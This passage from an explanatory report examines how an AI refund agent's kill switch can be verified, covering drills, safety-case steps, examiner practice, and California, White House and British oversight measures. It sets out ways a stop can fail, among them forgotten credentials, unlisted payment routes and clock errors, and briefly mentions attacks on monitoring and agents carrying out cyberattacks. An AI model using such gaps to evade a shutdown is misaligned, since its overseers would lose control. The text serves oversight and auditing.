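The two minutes are counted from the order to stop, not from the start of the fault, so a retailer who read only "stops within two minutes" might expect a much faster stop than the claim promises. On the Saturday of the double refunds, detecting the fault and deciding what to do took 70 minutes, so even if the claim had been true, the stop time would have been 72 minutes instead of 81.

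The Tuesday drill disproved the claim because the last duplicate refund went out five minutes after the order. Suppose the shop has since repaired the queue for foreign orders and held ten more drills, the slowest taking 95 seconds. Its argument now has five steps.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment provider refuses the agent's credential within a minute of the order | Drill results, and nightly tests on a spare credential | A temporary pass that stays valid after the shop revokes the credential |
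| The agent has no other way to send money | A design analysis listing every credential, queue and scheduled task | A route missing from the list, as the foreign queue was |
| In the second minute, the separate program establishes the state of every unfinished refund | Drills with a test refund left in each unfinished state, checked against bank statements | A bank that doesn't answer, or too many refunds to look up in time |
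| This evidence describes the agent now in service | The gate record, with the version, tools and permissions that managers approved | A change that never went through the gate |
| The stop works in emergencies as well as in drills | The incident log | A real stop that took longer than two minutes |

The whole argument is less certain than any one of its five steps. If the shop is 95% sure of each step, it can be about 77% sure of all five when the doubts are independent (0.95⁵), and perhaps only 75% sure when they are not.

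The hardest thing to show is that the agent has no other way to send money, because a drill tests only the routes somebody thought of. The shop needs a list that it didn't write, such as the payment provider's record of every credential that has sent money for the shop in the past three months. If that record includes a credential missing from the design analysis, the step fails.

The shop can calculate how many unfinished refunds the separate program can check in the one minute it has. If the bank allows 60 lookups a minute, the program can check 60 refunds. On a normal day only a few are waiting. But if the bank had been slow to confirm payments for an hour while a faulty agent sent five refunds a minute, 300 would be waiting and the lookups would take five minutes. The shop could ask the bank for a higher limit or restrict its claim to times when no more than 60 refunds are awaiting a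 reply. The restriction makes the claim less impressive but more useful, because the retailer then knows when not to rely on it.

The incident log contains one real stop, the Saturday incident, when payments continued for 11 minutes after the order to stop. The shop has since changed the design, so the incident doesn't refute the new claim, but no real stop supports it yet. The shop should list this as an open doubt. It can accept some doubts for a while if a named manager agrees and sets a date to review them.

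The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so the shop should ask someone else to write the doubts, preferably someone who gains nothing from the sale to the retailer.

### Inspecting documents and witnessing a test

An outside examiner who reads the records of a test may reach a different conclusion from one who watches it. After the Tuesday drill, an examiner who had read only the kill switch and payment system logs would have reported that the stop took one minute, while one watching the test cards would have seen the later refunds arrive.

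Documents are still the right place to start. They show who has authority to stop the agent, which changes managers approved, and what went wrong before. Reading them costs less than running a live test and helps the examiner decide what to test.

The examiner should choose the time of the drill. Suppose the kill switch works only when one experienced engineer is on duty, which is half the time. Every drill will succeed if the shop schedules them all for that engineer's shifts, but if the examiner picks five drill times at random, the chance that all five drills succeed is only about 3%. The shop can exclude some dates in advance, such as the days of holiday sales. The organiser needs an hour's notice to check the preconditions, but the person on duty should get no notice.

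During the drill, the examiner should watch raw records rather than the shop's dashboard. That means holding some of the test cards, getting statements directly from the bank, and checking that the systems' clocks agree. With a two-minute limit, a clock that is 30 seconds off could make a failure look like a pass.

In another drill, the examiner should block the main route to the kill switch and ask staff to use the backup. The backup has to meet the same deadline, because a late shutdown affects the retailer in the same way whichever login the shop used.

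The examiner should then look for activity outside the control. The payment provider's list may reveal a forgotten credential, and the cloud company's bill may reveal a server that nobody can explain. OpenAI already searches its own systems for inference engines not connected to Control Room. An outsider could run a similar search with different tools, since a company's own search may miss the same things its designers overlooked.

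Fixes for past failures also need a live test, because a repair record marked "closed" shows only that somebody thought the work was finished. The examiner should pick a few old failures and recreate the conditions that led to them, for instance by sending test refunds through the foreign queue and ordering a stop.

The examiner should repeat the tests after a major change, such as a new model, tool or payment provider. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would require an official check only after a company had reported carrying out an emergency order.

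The examiner's report should list the version tested, the date, every measured time and anything the shop refused to show. The retailer could then see, for example, that the stop worked on a Sunday night with the backup login, but that nobody had tested it while the bank was slow.

### California's order and audit laws

California has gone furthest towards requiring outside checks of this kind, although none is compulsory yet. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that asked officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals they had to consider. One was a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. Another was to place such an organisation inside the companies' laboratories for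 regular audits. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not itself require a kill switch.

Newsom said that a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. Auditors can't verify a kill switch until somebody has defined what must stop and how quickly.

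Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, was one of four experts who advised California. He counted whether a model can be reliably shut down among the hardest questions in AI safety governance (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

Newsom released the resulting recommendations on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*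 explains that the state would use this power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

The panel also wants developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A demonstration is better evidence than a written protocol, but a law would have to specify who schedules it, who observes it and how long the company has. The panel recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would let officials learn sooner about a failed shutdown.

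The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". The report covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. A refund agent would fall well outside that definition.

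Two laws that California passed in September set rules for AI auditors but don't require audits. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its findings or has a conflict of interest. No company has to hire one of these organisations before releasing an AI system. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

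The executive order brought both timetables forward. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813.

### Voluntary audits and access

On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could go back on its promise to have an auditor without breaking the law.

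Anthropic had promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator who works on site can see changes as they happen and needs less warning before a test. METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring show how much outsiders can find when a company gives them access. Whether embedded evaluators will test the kill switches depends on what the companies let them see and whether they are allowed to order a drill.

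Britain has relied on voluntary access for longer. Its AI Security Institute tested Astra before release and found attacks that OpenAI's own tests had missed. Yet the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including no independent verification of safety claims and no power to halt a deployment. Its report, published on the same day as California's recommendations, is only advice to the government.

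| Measure | What it covers | When it starts | Progress by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California executive order | Study of a verified kill switch, and faster work on two audit laws | September 18, 2026 | Recommendations published |
| California panel's recommendations | Demonstrated shutdown, required testing, emergency orders | Only if legislators act | Awaiting the new session |
| SB 813 | Criteria for independent verification organisations | Criteria due May 1, 2027 | In law since September 9, 2026 |
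| AB 1405 | Register of AI auditors | Key work due December 1, 2027 | Signed in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | September 29, 2026 | Signed by six companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised in September 2026 | No published shutdown test |

### Objections to audits

Companies usually pay for their own audits, and an auditor who fails a client may not get the next contract. Non-profits can face the same problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. SB 813 lets the audited company pay its auditor at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. Auditors still have a reason to please companies that might hire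 them again.

California's panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, license the auditors, and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence. Assignment deals with the pressure more directly, because a company could no longer choose a lenient auditor. The state would need enough expertise to assign good auditors. In the refund example, the retailer can solve much of the problem by choosing and paying the examiner itself.

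The panel would also put a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund a public computing service. While audits remain voluntary, the surcharge would give companies a reason to buy fewer of them.

A company has a legitimate reason not to publish the design of its kill switch, because an attacker who knows which service carries the stop order, and which credentials it doesn't cover, knows where to strike. But the company can use the same reason to hide a bad design. A witnessed test avoids most of this problem, because the examiner can see the design in private and publish only the claim, the conditions and the measured times. SB 813 takes a similar approach to auditors' annual reports. Auditors may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers still have to trust the examiner,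 which makes it more important who pays.

Certificates also age. Suppose the shop edits its agent once a week and each edit has a 1% chance of breaking the kill switch. After 50 edits, the chance that at least one has broken it is about 40%:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40

By then, an annual certificate would describe an agent that no longer exists. If nightly component tests caught 70% of these faults and the shop repaired them, the figure would fall to about 14%. A certificate should therefore apply to a named version, lapse after any change on an agreed list, and remain valid only while automatic tests continue between visits. The "ongoing" verification in California's executive order would make sense only under terms like these. But frequent visits cost money, so a small shop might reasonably save them for changes that affect payments.

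Finally, a company may learn to pass the test and do nothing more, especially if the reward for passing is large. One early version of SB 813 would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version replaced that with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, a court may take an audit into account but need not treat it as conclusive. That gives companies less reason to get audited, but it also means they can't use a certificate as a complete defence against claims from people their products have harmed. Such cases are already reaching the courts. In the week of the panel's report, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

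Another approach is to recognise companies that do better than the minimum. An analysis by the California Assembly describes a version of SB 813 with two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and one for systems that substantially exceed it. The final law does not include both sets. An examiner can achieve something similar by varying the test faults between visits and publishing measured times instead of a pass or fail. A company that stops its agent in 20 seconds and one that takes 119 both meet a two-minute limit, but a retailer choosing between them would want to know their times.
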